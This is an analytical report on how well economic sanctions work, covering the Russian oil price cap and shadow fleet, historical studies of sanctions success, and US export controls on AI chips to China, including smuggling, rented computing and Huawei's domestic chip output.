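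The price cap on Russian oil was meant to work like a tax, keeping the oil on the market while reducing what Russia earned from it. From December 2022, the G7 countries, the European Union and Australia let their companies ship or insure Russian crude only if it sold for $60 a barrel or less. Russia got around the cap by using a shadow fleet of ageing tankers with obscure owners and no Western insurance.

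Suppose Russian crude would sell for $80 a barrel without the $60 cap, and a shadow tanker costs $12 a barrel more than an ordinary one. Russia gets $60 if it obeys the cap and $68 if it uses the shadow fleet, so the fleet cuts its loss from $20 a barrel to $12. If the market price falls to $65, obeying the cap costs Russia only $5 a barrel, and ordinary tankers become the better choice. The fleet's share of trade should therefore rise with the oil price. KSE Institute's *Russia Chartbook* (2026) reports that higher prices lifted the fleet's share of Russia's seaborne oil exports from 63 to 67 per cent in October 2026.

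### How often sanctions succeed

*Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues, 2007) studied 174 cases from 1914 to 2000 and counted about a third as successes. It scored each case from 1 to 4 for how far the sanctioning side got what it wanted, and from 1 to 4 for how much the sanctions contributed. A case was a success if the product of the two scores was at least 9, so it could qualify even if the target gave way only in part or the sanctioning side also used force.

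| Type of case | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Modest goals, such as freeing a political prisoner | 51% |
| All other goals | 30% |
| Cordial relations beforehand | 46% |
| Neutral relations beforehand | 33% |
| Antagonistic relations beforehand | 19% |
| Target is a democracy | 47% |
| Target is an autocracy | 28% |

Excluding the extreme case of Iraq, successful sanctions cost the target an average of 3.3 per cent of its national product, while failed sanctions cost 1.6 per cent. Friends and trading partners gave in more often than enemies, partly because they had more to lose.

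An earlier edition of the study claimed that sanctions had succeeded in 40 of 115 cases. Pape (1997), in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, accepted only five of those successes, or 4 per cent of all the cases. By his count, force settled 18 of the other 35, and in eight there was no evidence that the target made the concession. Six weren't economic sanctions, and three were unclear.

The two sides were partly answering different questions. Hufbauer and colleagues asked whether sanctions contributed to a result, while Pape asked whether they could change a government's political behaviour without force. Pape also excluded attempts to weaken an enemy's military capacity, so his figure doesn't cover denial. The two sides disagree less than their percentages suggest, since Hufbauer and colleagues concede that sanctions alone seldom achieve even a modest part of an ambitious goal. Pape's stricter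 test is more relevant to a weak controller, which can't back its sanctions with a credible threat of war.

Neither count provides much evidence about strong targets. In the median case of the 2007 study, the sanctioning side's economy was nearly 105 times the size of the target's. Relative size made little difference to success within the sample, but we can't infer from such a sample what would happen if the target's economy were larger.

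### Threats that never become sanctions

A target that expects sanctions to hurt more than conceding has good reason to concede before they begin. Governments therefore end up imposing sanctions disproportionately on targets that were determined to resist, had prepared for sanctions, or didn't believe the threat.

Suppose a government makes 100 threats and 40 of the targets concede. It imposes sanctions on the other 60, and 15 of those concede later. Only 25 per cent of the imposed sanctions succeed, but the government gets its way in 55 per cent of the disputes.

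The success rate of real sanctions is harder to measure because some threats may work without being carried out. *How Vulnerable is India's Economy to Foreign Sanctions?* (Veetil, 2026) cites a large dataset of 1,412 cases from 1945 to 2005, of which 567 were threats that nobody carried out. Some of those targets gave in, but some of the threats were bluffs. If a third of the 845 imposed sanctions succeeded, the overall success rate could range from 20 per cent, with none of the 567 threats working, to 60 per cent, with all of them working.

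Selection can't explain every failure. Western governments publicly threatened severe sanctions before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, but the threat didn't prevent the invasion, and the sanctions that followed haven't ended the war.

### Whether pressure works early or not at all

Dizaji and van Bergeijk (2012), in *Early phase success and long run failure of economic sanctions*, used data from Hufbauer and colleagues to show that 55 per cent of successful sanctions since 1945 succeeded within two years, while only 23 per cent of failures were that short. If a third of all cases succeed, these figures imply that sanctions lasting less than two years succeeded about 54 per cent of the time, and longer ones about 23 per cent.

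A lower success rate among long-running sanctions doesn't prove that pressure fades. Sanctions usually end when they succeed, while failed ones can last for decades, and easy disputes tend to settle first.

The paper does give an economic reason to expect the effect of sanctions to fade. The damage shrinks as the target moves workers and machines from its export industries into making what it used to import. Because reversing that move would be expensive, having the sanctions lifted also becomes less valuable to the target.

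Dizaji and van Bergeijk tested whether Iran fitted this pattern by estimating how falls in its oil income had affected its economy and politics since the 1960s. In their fullest model, a fall in oil income significantly reduced imports only in the second and third years, and income per person for about five years. An index of democracy improved at first and later worsened. In the published version, *Potential early phase success and ultimate failure of economic sanctions* (2013), the political improvement was significant for only two years, and the effect turned negative after six or seven.

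This is weak evidence about sanctions. The model used fewer than 50 yearly observations and treated any fall in oil income as an embargo. It also measured democracy, while the 2012 sanctions were mainly about Iran's nuclear programme. Iran did accept an interim nuclear agreement in November 2013, 16 months after the European oil embargo began, and a fuller one in 2015. But Iran had also elected a new president, and the United States had softened its demands. After the United States left the agreement in 2018 and restored its sanctions, Iran expanded the programme.

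The economic harm from sanctions can last longer than the leverage they give, because a government can't get back lost years of growth by conceding. The economists Matthias Neuenkirch and Florian Neumeier estimated in 2015 that United Nations sanctions slowed growth for about ten years and left income per person roughly a quarter lower. Many of the targets were already at war or in crisis, so some of that loss would probably have happened anyway.

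It can still serve denial. Farzanegan (2023) finds that sanctions reduced Iran's military spending, though the black market in foreign currency grew.

### Russian oil since 2022

Russia's main export crude, Urals, normally sells for a few dollars a barrel less than Brent. *How oil price discounts became a barometer of the sanction's effectiveness* (Aris, 2025) treats this discount as a measure of how well sanctions are working. The discount widened sharply when European buyers withdrew in 2022, and was again about $30 after the European Union's embargo on seaborne crude and the price cap began that December. It then narrowed as Russia acquired tankers and found customers in India and China.

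In October 2025 the United States imposed sanctions on Rosneft and Lukoil, Russia's two largest oil companies. India's five largest refineries refused shipments due after 21 November, and Chinese state companies stopped buying directly from the two, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Russia's flagship oil price drops as buyers retreat ahead of US sanctions*. Ukrainska Pravda's *Russia selling oil at year's record discounts* (2025) reported that the discount on Russian oil rose from $13–14 a barrel at the start of November to $19.40 on 10 November. About 180 million barrels of Russian crude were soon at sea, 28 per cent more than in August, according to SCEEUS's *Sanctions on Rosneft and Lukoil*.

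A year later the discount was even wider. The Moscow Times' *Russian Oil Discounts Hit 3-Year High as Middle East Supplies Recover* (2026) attributes this to weak demand and high shipping costs.

| Date | Discount to Brent, per barrel | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 21 February 2022 | $3.82 | Aris |
| Second quarter of 2022 (peak) | $31.90 | Ukrainska Pravda |
| First quarter of 2023 (peak) | $30 | Ukrainska Pravda |
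| Just before the sanctions of October 2025 | $12–13 | The Kyiv Independent |
| December 2025 | $24 | SCEEUS |
| October 2026 | $22.30 | KSE Institute |
| Early November 2026 | $31–33 | The Moscow Times |

A given dollar discount is a smaller share of the price when oil is expensive. The $24 discount in December 2025 was 37 per cent of the Brent price, while the $22.30 discount in October 2026 was about 18 per cent.

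Little of the discount on Russian oil goes to the buyers. In early November 2026, Urals crude was $31 a barrel below Brent at Russia's Baltic ports but only $2.25 below it on arrival in India. The other $29 or so went mostly to shipowners, insurers and traders. Some of them are probably Russian, in which case part of the money returns to Russia. The war with Iran had also made shipping more expensive for everyone, so sanctions don't explain the whole gap.

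If October's discount applied to all 5.3 million barrels a day of Russia's crude exports, and about $4 a barrel of it was normal, the extra discount cost Russia about $3 billion that month. Its oil exports earned $21.1 billion.

The world oil price matters much more than the discount on Urals. Urals rose from $56.60 in February 2026 to $112.30 in April because of the war with Iran, according to *Därför blev oljeprisrallyt ingen räddning för Ryssland* (Andersen, 2026). That rise was two and a half times October's discount. Russia's fossil fuel exports earned €754 million a day in October, the most since December 2022 (Wickenden, 2026, *Monthly analysis of Russian fossil fuel exports and sanctions*). Urals then fell to about $64 at Russia's western ports in November, mostly because Brent fell, according to *Prices For Russian Oil Have Plummeted* (Charter'97, 2026).

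The Russian government's oil and gas revenue was nevertheless 14 per cent lower in the first ten months of 2026 than a year earlier. Most of that fall should not be credited to sanctions. The Insider's *Russia's oil and gas revenues fall 17% in 2026* (2026) attributes the decline over the first nine months to Ukrainian attacks on oil facilities and a stronger rouble. KSE Institute also cites larger government payments to refineries to compensate them for selling fuel cheaply at home.

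### Which measures kept costing Russia money

Europe's refusal to buy Russian oil has needed the least enforcement. For decades European refineries were built to process Urals crude, and Russia could supply them by pipeline or a short sea voyage. Shipping it to India or China cost about $18–20 a barrel in September 2026 (Voloshin 2026, *Holding its ground*). Russia can't use front companies to avoid the longer voyage, though freight rates may fall.

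American threats against buyers and banks also worked, at least for a time, because a large Indian refinery or Chinese bank would lose more without access to dollars than without Russian business. But how well such threats work depends on how badly buyers need the oil. By October 2026, with the Iran war limiting other supplies, Indian buyers were paying up to $3 a barrel more than Brent for Urals delivered to their ports.

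Sanctions were also effective where Russia needed rare equipment. In 2023, the US sanctioned Arctic LNG 2, a project to export liquefied gas from northern Russia. The project needed gas tankers that can sail through ice. Few existed, and they are much harder to replace than a chip that fits in a suitcase. The plant loaded its first cargo in August 2024 but didn't deliver one to a buyer until a year later, in China.

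### What enforcement can do

Suppose smugglers spend 20 on each component they send. If customs officers seize half, each component that arrives has cost 40. The cost rises to 80 if they seize three-quarters, and to 200 if they seize nine-tenths. A factory that values the component at 100 stops buying once officers seize more than 80 per cent. Below that rate, better enforcement makes the components more expensive but doesn't stop the factory from buying them.

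Higher premiums also attract more smugglers, whose competition brings them back down. Russia's oil discount fell by more than half between early 2023 and autumn 2025 as the shadow fleet grew.

Hufbauer and colleagues advise governments to impose their harshest sanctions at once. Iacoviello (2025), in *International Economic Sanctions*, also finds that gradual escalation and weak enforcement give targets time to adapt. The European embargo on seaborne Russian crude began more than nine months after the invasion of Ukraine, and the United States took more than three and a half years to blacklist both Rosneft and Lukoil. But Western governments had a reason to wait, because a sudden loss of Russian oil would have raised prices for their own voters.

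As trade routes change, governments have to change what they target. By October 2025 the European Union had blacklisted 558 tankers, according to EPRINC's *Impact of Recent U.S. and EU Sanctions*. Many of these ships kept sailing, some under the flags of countries that had never registered them. European navies then began boarding tankers, since international law lets a warship stop a vessel that has no genuine flag.

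Russia responded by putting the tankers on its own register. FleetLeaks' *Russia Absorbs Shadow Fleet Tankers at Record Pace* (2026) reports that 86 switched to the Russian flag between July and early October 2026. The number of shadow tankers under false flags fell from 120 to 48 in a year, according to FleetLeaks' *Russia's Shadow Fleet Expands Under Own Flag* (2026), and Russian warships began escorting tankers through the English Channel and the Danish straits. The switch makes the ships easier to identify as Russian, but a European navy that boards one now risks a fight with Russia.

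## Chip export controls: smuggling, rented computing and relaxed rules

AI chips are much easier to smuggle than oil, and companies can use them without importing them. Since October 2022 the United States has tried to stop China from getting enough chips to match American AI. At first the aim was to deny China the chips, not to bargain with them, since no Chinese concession would have ended the policy. But Chinese companies have bought restricted chips from smugglers, rented them in other countries and, in 2026, bought some with American permission.

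### Who controls the supply

The American company Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips, and TSMC makes them in Taiwan with lithography machines, which print circuits using light. Only the Dutch company ASML builds the most advanced of those machines. Each chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that feed it data quickly. The South Korean companies SK Hynix and Samsung and the American company Micron make nearly all of it. According to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026), suppliers of memory and advanced packaging have struggled to keep up with demand.

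The United States can restrict chips that never pass through its territory because its foreign direct product rule requires an American licence for certain foreign goods made with American technology. It still needs allies to control the rest of the supply chain. The Dutch government, for example, decides whether ASML may sell its chipmaking machines to China, and has never let it sell the most advanced ones there.

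This chain makes it hard for China to copy the chips. It does little to stop a trader from reselling a finished server.

### Each rule and the way around it

The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, writes the American rules. Its first rule covered chips that exceeded limits on both computing speed and the rate of data transfer between chips. Nvidia then sold China the A800 and H800, which had slower data transfer. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) extended the rule to such chips a year later, and Nvidia then designed the H20, which had much less computing power.

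| Date | American rule or decision | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences for chips above two performance limits | Nvidia designed the A800 and H800 for China |
| October 2023 | Stricter limits, and licences for Chinese-owned companies in any country | Nvidia designed the H20, and smuggling grew |
| December 2024 | Controls on high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking equipment | Chinese companies drew on memory they had stockpiled |
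| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system | The government announced in May that it would not enforce it |
| April 2025 | Licences for the H20 | The government relented in July, but China then restricted H20 imports |
| September 2025 | Restrictions on companies that blacklisted firms own | The government suspended them for a year in November |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case licences for the more powerful H200 | China received relatively few |
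| November 2026 | Licences for chips in data centres that rent computing to Chinese companies | Owners put thousands of chips up for sale |

The A800 and H800 chips stayed legal for about a year, while renting computing power stayed legal for more than four years after the first controls, even though it didn't require a new chip or smuggling.

### Counting smuggled chips

Researchers have to estimate smuggling from the cases that come to light. CNAS (2025), an American think tank, gave a median estimate of around 140,000 chips smuggled into China in 2024, but thought anything from 10,000 to several hundred thousand was possible. The median estimate would be 10 per cent of the AI training capacity China acquired that year.

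Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents for the computing power smuggled into China through the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022. The median estimate is about a third of the computing capacity inside China.

Epoch AI reached this figure in two ways. First, it added up the chips in indictments and press investigations, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted the total for false accusations and undetected cases. Second, it multiplied the number of black-market sellers in China by their likely sales. Reporters had found between 70 and 100 sellers in 2024, and Epoch AI assumed that each sold between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. The first method gives a median of 530,000 and the second 700,000.

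The estimate depends heavily on how much smuggling goes undetected. Suppose 150,000 H100-equivalents from the known cases reached China. The total would be 1.5 million if investigators find a tenth of all smuggling, 600,000 if they find a quarter, and under 190,000 if they find four-fifths. Epoch AI considers all three detection rates plausible and bases its middle value partly on how often investigators detect tax evasion and corporate fraud.

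Two cases account for almost 90 per cent of the computing power in Epoch AI's list. In one, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips. The other involves Megaspeed, and the evidence for it is weaker.

### The Megaspeed investigation

Megaspeed is a Singaporean company with close ties to China. It imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025, and rented many of them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. Nvidia audited Megaspeed in late 2025 at the American government's request and found about 86,000 of the chips, but not the other 50,000.

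Grunewald (2026) reports in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that two of the eight data centre operators Nvidia said it had visited denied having Megaspeed's servers. Nvidia later said it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all the chips. Megaspeed denies smuggling any. If Nvidia is right, the alleged total in Epoch AI's list falls by about two-fifths.

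Nvidia was checking Megaspeed, a customer that had brought it billions of dollars in sales. A seller has little reason to look hard for smuggling by a good customer. Fortune (2026) says the American system relies on companies' own compliance programmes. Yet in most of the cases Grunewald describes, a little-known company ordered far more chips than it had an obvious use for, and got them.

Some buyers are hard to trace even inside China. According to Chinese financing documents cited by Grunewald, the AI company Moonshot rents banned Nvidia servers from a drone distributor. The distributor had bought the servers from a company owned by an internet alcohol retailer. Moonshot disputes the documents.

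### What trade statistics can show

The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips had ended up in China (Patel, Doug and colleagues, *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen*, 2026). That is enough power to run nearly 1.1 million H100s, if each uses about 1.4 kilowatts including its share of the server and cooling. That count is well above Epoch AI's median but inside its range, and SemiAnalysis's figure includes most of 2026.

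The 1.5-gigawatt figure comes from the firm's private model of where chips go. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) supports the figure with public trade statistics. When a server goes from Taiwan to Malaysia and then to China, Taiwan records an export to Malaysia, while China records an import from Taiwan because the server was made there. China's reported server imports from Taiwan are 75 times Taiwan's reported server exports to China. Smugglers may declare the servers truthfully on arrival because selling them is legal in China.

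The gap in the public statistics doesn't by itself show that any AI chips were smuggled, because ordinary servers, which anyone may sell to China, fall under the same customs code and can also be shipped through Malaysia. Nanos and colleagues go too far in calling the statistics "infallible".

Prices are better evidence. Servers that reached China through Malaysia and Indonesia cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000. If an ordinary server costs $10,000 and an AI server $450,000, an average of $400,000 implies nearly nine in ten were AI servers. But the statistics don't show which chips were inside or whether the seller had a licence. Nanos and colleagues also believe re-exports from the United States are the largest source of these chips, and licensed H200s take that route too.

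Public statistics point to at least $11 billion of suspicious trade in 2026. Grunewald reports that the $2.5 billion of servers in the Supermicro case would have needed over 100 megawatts. At that rate, $11 billion of servers would need around 440 megawatts, which is less than a third of the 1.5 gigawatts. The rest depends on earlier years and on private data that outsiders can't check.

Smuggled chips cost more, as other goods under sanctions do. Epoch AI puts black-market prices at 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, so a $400,000 server might cost a Chinese buyer $600,000 to $800,000. Many buyers have evidently been willing to pay that.

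### Renting chips abroad

Until November 2026, a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia needed an American licence to buy an advanced Nvidia chip but could legally rent one in a local data centre. Renting was legal because the Bureau of Industry and Security had decided in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not an export (*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, 2026).

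Cloud companies don't publish how much computing they rent to Chinese customers, so estimates rest on assumptions. In *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, King (2026) calculates that even a modest share of American cloud capacity could have increased China's AI computing by over 60 per cent. Grunewald thinks smuggled and rented chips together probably make up almost half of the AI computing available to China.

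Rented chips give the United States leverage that smuggled chips don't. Patel and colleagues point out that American officials can monitor what Chinese labs do on rented chips and cut off their access almost instantly, while American companies keep the profits. This is a good argument if the aim is to coerce China, but a weaker one if the aim is to deny it advanced AI, because a lab that rents chips for three months to train a model still has the model when the lease ends.

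### The rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips now needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use the chips to provide a lot of computing power to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. The same applies if a company's ultimate parent is based in one of those places. The rule doesn't declare every rental an export.

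The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s, or a smaller number of newer chips. Labs train leading models on tens of thousands of chips. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), linked data centres count as one, so an operator can't get around the limit just by splitting a large customer's computing among several buildings.

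The main terms are:

- Data centres that already provided this much computing to such companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue. Otherwise they face future export restrictions.
- A data centre that bought its chips for other customers needs a licence if it later starts serving Chinese ones on this scale.
- Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil need a licence whoever the customers are. American-owned companies are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments.
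- Commercial recommendation systems, such as those that online shops use to suggest products, are exempt from the limits on remote access.

Officials will decide licence applications case by case, so the effect depends on how many they approve. Under the rule, countries that tolerate evasion could also face import restrictions and tighter chip controls. But Nanos and colleagues wrote in December that Chinese companies could still legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad.

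*Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reports that Nvidia had imposed a 51 per cent non-Chinese quota on its overseas cloud partners before the announcement. Soon after the announcement, sellers offered thousands of B300s, among Nvidia's most advanced chips, and Asian data centres looked for American tenants. *US moves to 'close off indirect access' as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026) reports that rental prices dipped and that Nvidia reportedly stopped shipping servers to four Southeast Asian countries. Banks also paused some data-centre loans.

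These reports show that data centre owners expect to lose Chinese customers, but they don't yet show how much computing Chinese companies have lost, since existing operators still have time to apply for licences. B300s also remained on sale in Shenzhen, and some of the chips owners are now selling could end up there.

### Permission to sell the H200

While some officials were trying to close these gaps, the United States loosened its rules on direct sales. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell H200s to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25 per cent of the proceeds. An H200 has nearly seven times the computing speed of an H20.

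The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026) ended a presumption that officials would refuse licences and introduced case-by-case review. It limits total shipments of each product to China and Macau to half of what American customers receive. If Americans bought 400,000 H200s, China and Macau together could buy up to 200,000. Sellers have to show that the exports won't delay American orders, and buyers have to screen anyone who uses the chips remotely.

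China bought far fewer H200s than many people expected. Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 had entered mainland China by November 2026, less than a third of the number of Nvidia chips Megaspeed imported. At an assumed $30,000 each, they would have brought in $1.2 billion, including $300 million for the American government.

The Chinese government was largely responsible for sales staying low after the United States relaxed its embargo. It had discouraged purchases of the H20 after the United States allowed them again in July 2025, and in 2026 it promoted Chinese chips. TrendForce (2026), a market research firm, still considered H200 shipments highly uncertain in August.

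### Why the United States gave way

The controls are expensive for the companies that must refuse sales. China had imported almost $18 billion of H20s by April 2025, when the licence requirement stopped the trade. Huang lobbied Trump to allow some direct sales and to keep the controls loose. The seller bears a large loss, while the benefit of a weaker rival is spread across everyone who fears it, as with the coalition that withholds a metal. The 25 per cent charge also gave the government a financial interest in sales.

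Officials had other goals too. The H200 decision came after Trump and Xi Jinping met in South Korea in October 2025 to settle a trade dispute in which China had restricted rare earth exports. After the meeting, the United States suspended for a year its restrictions on affiliates of blacklisted companies.

The government was also divided. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the November 2026 rule, although the Commerce Department normally writes such rules and asks others for comments. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, concluded that Commerce had resisted "to the bitter end", according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*. In February 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology had already complained in *A Changing Export Control Landscape* of mixed signals, with the government reopening sales while Congress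 considered limits on renting.

### Does selling keep China dependent?

Supporters of sales argue that Chinese companies with access to Nvidia chips have less reason to buy Chinese ones. Engineers who write their software for Nvidia's system find it hard to switch, and Chinese chipmakers lose customers whose purchases would have paid for improvements. Gerlagh and Liski's oil exporter similarly supplies generously to discourage a substitute. Patel and colleagues claim more modestly that access to American chips leaves China "even slightly" less motivated to use its own.

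This argument suits coercion better than denial. Suppose China has 40 units of computing for every 100 in the United States and would take six years to catch up without American chips. Selling it 30 units would cut the gap from 60 to 30. To keep the total gap, added up over the years, from shrinking, the sales would have to delay China's catching up by another six years. A controller that wants concessions can accept a smaller gap more easily, because it can threaten to take away the 30 units.

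The threat of a cutoff works less well if the target expects it. AI Central argues that Chinese planners learned from repeated reversals not to rely on American chips. The United States allowed the H20, stopped it and allowed it again within about a year and a half. China had launched a $47.5 billion semiconductor fund in May 2024, well before the United States decided to allow H200 sales, so those sales could hardly have persuaded it not to invest.

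Events in 2026 mostly support the critics. TrendForce expected domestic suppliers to take nearly 90 per cent of China's market for high-end AI chips that year, although that figure presumably excludes smuggled and rented chips. China AI Dispatch reports that Huang told analysts Nvidia had "largely conceded" the market to China's Huawei. American suppliers can't keep China dependent on their chips if the Chinese government tells companies not to buy them.

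Chinese companies still wanted Nvidia chips enough to pay smugglers for them or rent them abroad, so their engineers remained partly dependent on the chips even as their government tried to end that dependence. Steady sales from the beginning might have slowed Chinese investment more, but sales that began after three years of restrictions are a poor test of that.

### How much the controls reduced China's computing

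ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China can use about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. The total includes legal imports, smuggled chips, Chinese chips and rented capacity abroad. A second ChinaTalk analysis, based on how much computing China's AI companies would need for their work, also arrived at 2.8 million, though its author warned that the two estimates could be wrong in ways that cancel out.

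| Source | H100-equivalents | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Smuggled chips | 660,000 | Epoch AI, through 2025 |
| Rented chips | 700,000–1.1 million | Calculated from the estimates by Grunewald, ChinaTalk, King and Epoch AI |
| Licensed H200s | 40,000 | Grunewald, to November 2026 |
| H20s sold before the April 2025 restriction | 220,000 | Epoch AI |

The range for rented chips is rough, and the estimates behind it cover slightly different periods. The lower figure is almost half of ChinaTalk's total, minus the smuggled chips. The higher figure comes from applying King's 60 per cent to the 1.9 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI's figures imply were inside China.

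There is no good estimate of how many chips China would have had without controls, but a rough calculation is possible. Epoch AI's figures imply that the world had about 22 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Nvidia said in 2023 that China and other restricted places had been providing 20 to 25 per cent of its data centre revenue. With the same share of the world's chips, China would have had 4.4 to 5.5 million, so 2.8 million would be a reduction of between a third and a half.

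Without smuggled, rented and licensed chips, China would have had only about 1.0 to 1.4 million. On these figures, those three sources gave China between a third and just over half of the computing that airtight controls would have denied it. Smuggling and renting each contributed far more than licensed H200s.

China's share might have fallen even without controls, because American companies increased their spending quickly after 2023. Airtight controls might also have pushed China to make more of its own chips. If the top of ChinaTalk's range, 4.8 million, is correct, the controls reduced China's total computing only slightly or not at all, though Chinese companies still paid black-market prices for some of it.

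## Chip export controls: home-made chips and needing fewer of them

Smuggled and rented chips keep Chinese companies dependent on American designs. To end that dependence, China has to make enough good chips of its own or learn to do the same work with fewer. It made progress on both in 2026. But its chipmakers still need machines and memory that other countries control, and the algorithms that save computing power help American companies too.

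### How many chips Huawei makes

Huawei designs China's leading AI chips, the Ascend series, and the Chinese manufacturer SMIC makes a growing share of them. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, nearly twice as many as in 2025, and that Nvidia will produce 5.9 million chips. Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, has about half the computing speed of Nvidia's H100 from 2022 and about a seventh that of Nvidia's B300.

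Huawei's output for 2026 is 880,000 H100-equivalents and Nvidia's is 23 million, a gap of roughly 25 times according to Somala and Bye (2026) in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*. At the end of Epoch AI's range most favourable to Huawei, its output is still only 6 per cent of Nvidia's.

In September, Huawei shelved plans to sell AI chips worldwide because demand in China already exceeded its supply, according to *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026).

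### Memory is the tightest limit

What holds back Huawei's production most is high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI worked out where the memory for each type of chip probably comes from.

| Chip | Units in 2026 | Likely source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower, ordinary memory, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | High-bandwidth memory from a foreign stockpile or smugglers |
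| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese high-bandwidth memory |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled high-bandwidth memory |

About a third of these chips therefore use foreign memory. Chinese companies bought about 13 million stacks of this memory in late 2024, just before the American controls took effect, and Epoch AI expects them to run out in 2026. The smuggling figure is a guess based on the sales of two distributors, and Epoch AI calls it highly speculative.

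Akimitsu gives the market for this memory a concentration score of 4,174, far below the 10,000 for the most advanced lithography machines. Yet memory is the more pressing shortage. The controls cover all three companies in the market, so for China the three are almost like a single supplier.

Chinese companies are building memory factories quickly. Epoch AI estimates what Huawei could make with Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone, and splits its disadvantage into two factors:

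- In 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable memory, and fits 2.7 times as much computing power to each gigabyte. Multiplied together, these give a gap of nearly 200 times.
- In 2028 Nvidia has only 11 times as much memory, but about nine times as much computing power per gigabyte, so the gap is still about 100 times.

Most of the memory shortage goes away in two years, but Nvidia's chips improve so much in the meantime that the overall gap only halves. Huawei reaches about 3 per cent of Nvidia's output in 2028 if output is measured by how fast the chips can move data, compared with 1 per cent if it is measured by how fast they calculate.

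Epoch AI also modelled an optimistic case in which China's capacity to make this memory grows 18-fold between the end of 2026 and the end of 2030. Huawei would then produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. That is at most 18 per cent of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028, but several times China's current total computing power.

### Printing smaller circuits

The most advanced lithography machines print with extreme ultraviolet light (EUV), and China has never been able to buy one. SMIC uses older machines that print with deep ultraviolet light (DUV), so it has to build up the finest patterns in several passes, which is slow and spoils more chips. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, half as many as the TSMC process behind Nvidia's newest chips.

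A single flaw can ruin a chip, so large chips fail more often than small ones. In an example from Epoch AI, if 70 per cent of 137-square-millimetre phone chips work, the same density of flaws would leave only 12 per cent of 800-square-millimetre chips working. The 70 per cent is an assumption, not a measurement of SMIC's factories. Huawei shrank each piece of silicon from 665 to 400 square millimetres between the 910C and the 950, probably to get more working chips from each wafer. By the same arithmetic, that would raise the working share from about 18 to 35 per cent.

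Huawei's long-term plan is to stack layers of circuits, which increases density without better lithography. Its first stacked Ascend chip is due in 2030, about two years after Nvidia's. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind until then. The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) also reports that Huawei's chips trail Nvidia's best, and that the next model, the Ascend 960, will go on sale in 2027.

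China has begun to make its own DUV machines of the kind SMIC needs, as Li (2026) reports in *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes*. But James (2026), in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, puts China's output at five machines a year, compared with ASML's 130. China also has a prototype EUV machine, but it had not produced any chips by August 2026.

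In October the start-up Langdao Silex unveiled an EUV light source and said that 90 per cent of its parts were Chinese. The light source produces 15 watts, and Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, reports that mass production is three to five years away. A light source is only one part of a lithography machine. Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, cites experts who doubt that China can develop a viable machine within a decade. If they are right, China will not have its own substitute for foreign EUV machines until after 2036, at least 14 years after the first chip controls.

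China has a reason to exaggerate its progress. Ahn Jin-ho, an engineer whom Jo interviewed, thinks China's announcements are partly meant to persuade the United States that its restrictions are pointless. Whoever controls a resource has less to lose by selling it if they believe a substitute is nearly ready.

### Chinese chips at work

In December 2026 the Chinese AI company DeepSeek released the software it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model on Huawei's Ascend 950 chips. The chips were already handling a lot of customer traffic, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). Over a two-hour period, requests averaged about 98,000 tokens (small pieces of text). The model typically began replying within 277 milliseconds and then wrote about 138 tokens a second.

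Those are good speeds, but the chips did less work than the length of the requests suggests. The Chinese science newspaper 科技日报 reported in *DeepSeek再开源 国产算力再提速* (2026) that DeepSeek could reuse stored results for 97.2 per cent of the input. That left fewer than 3,000 new tokens to process in an average request.

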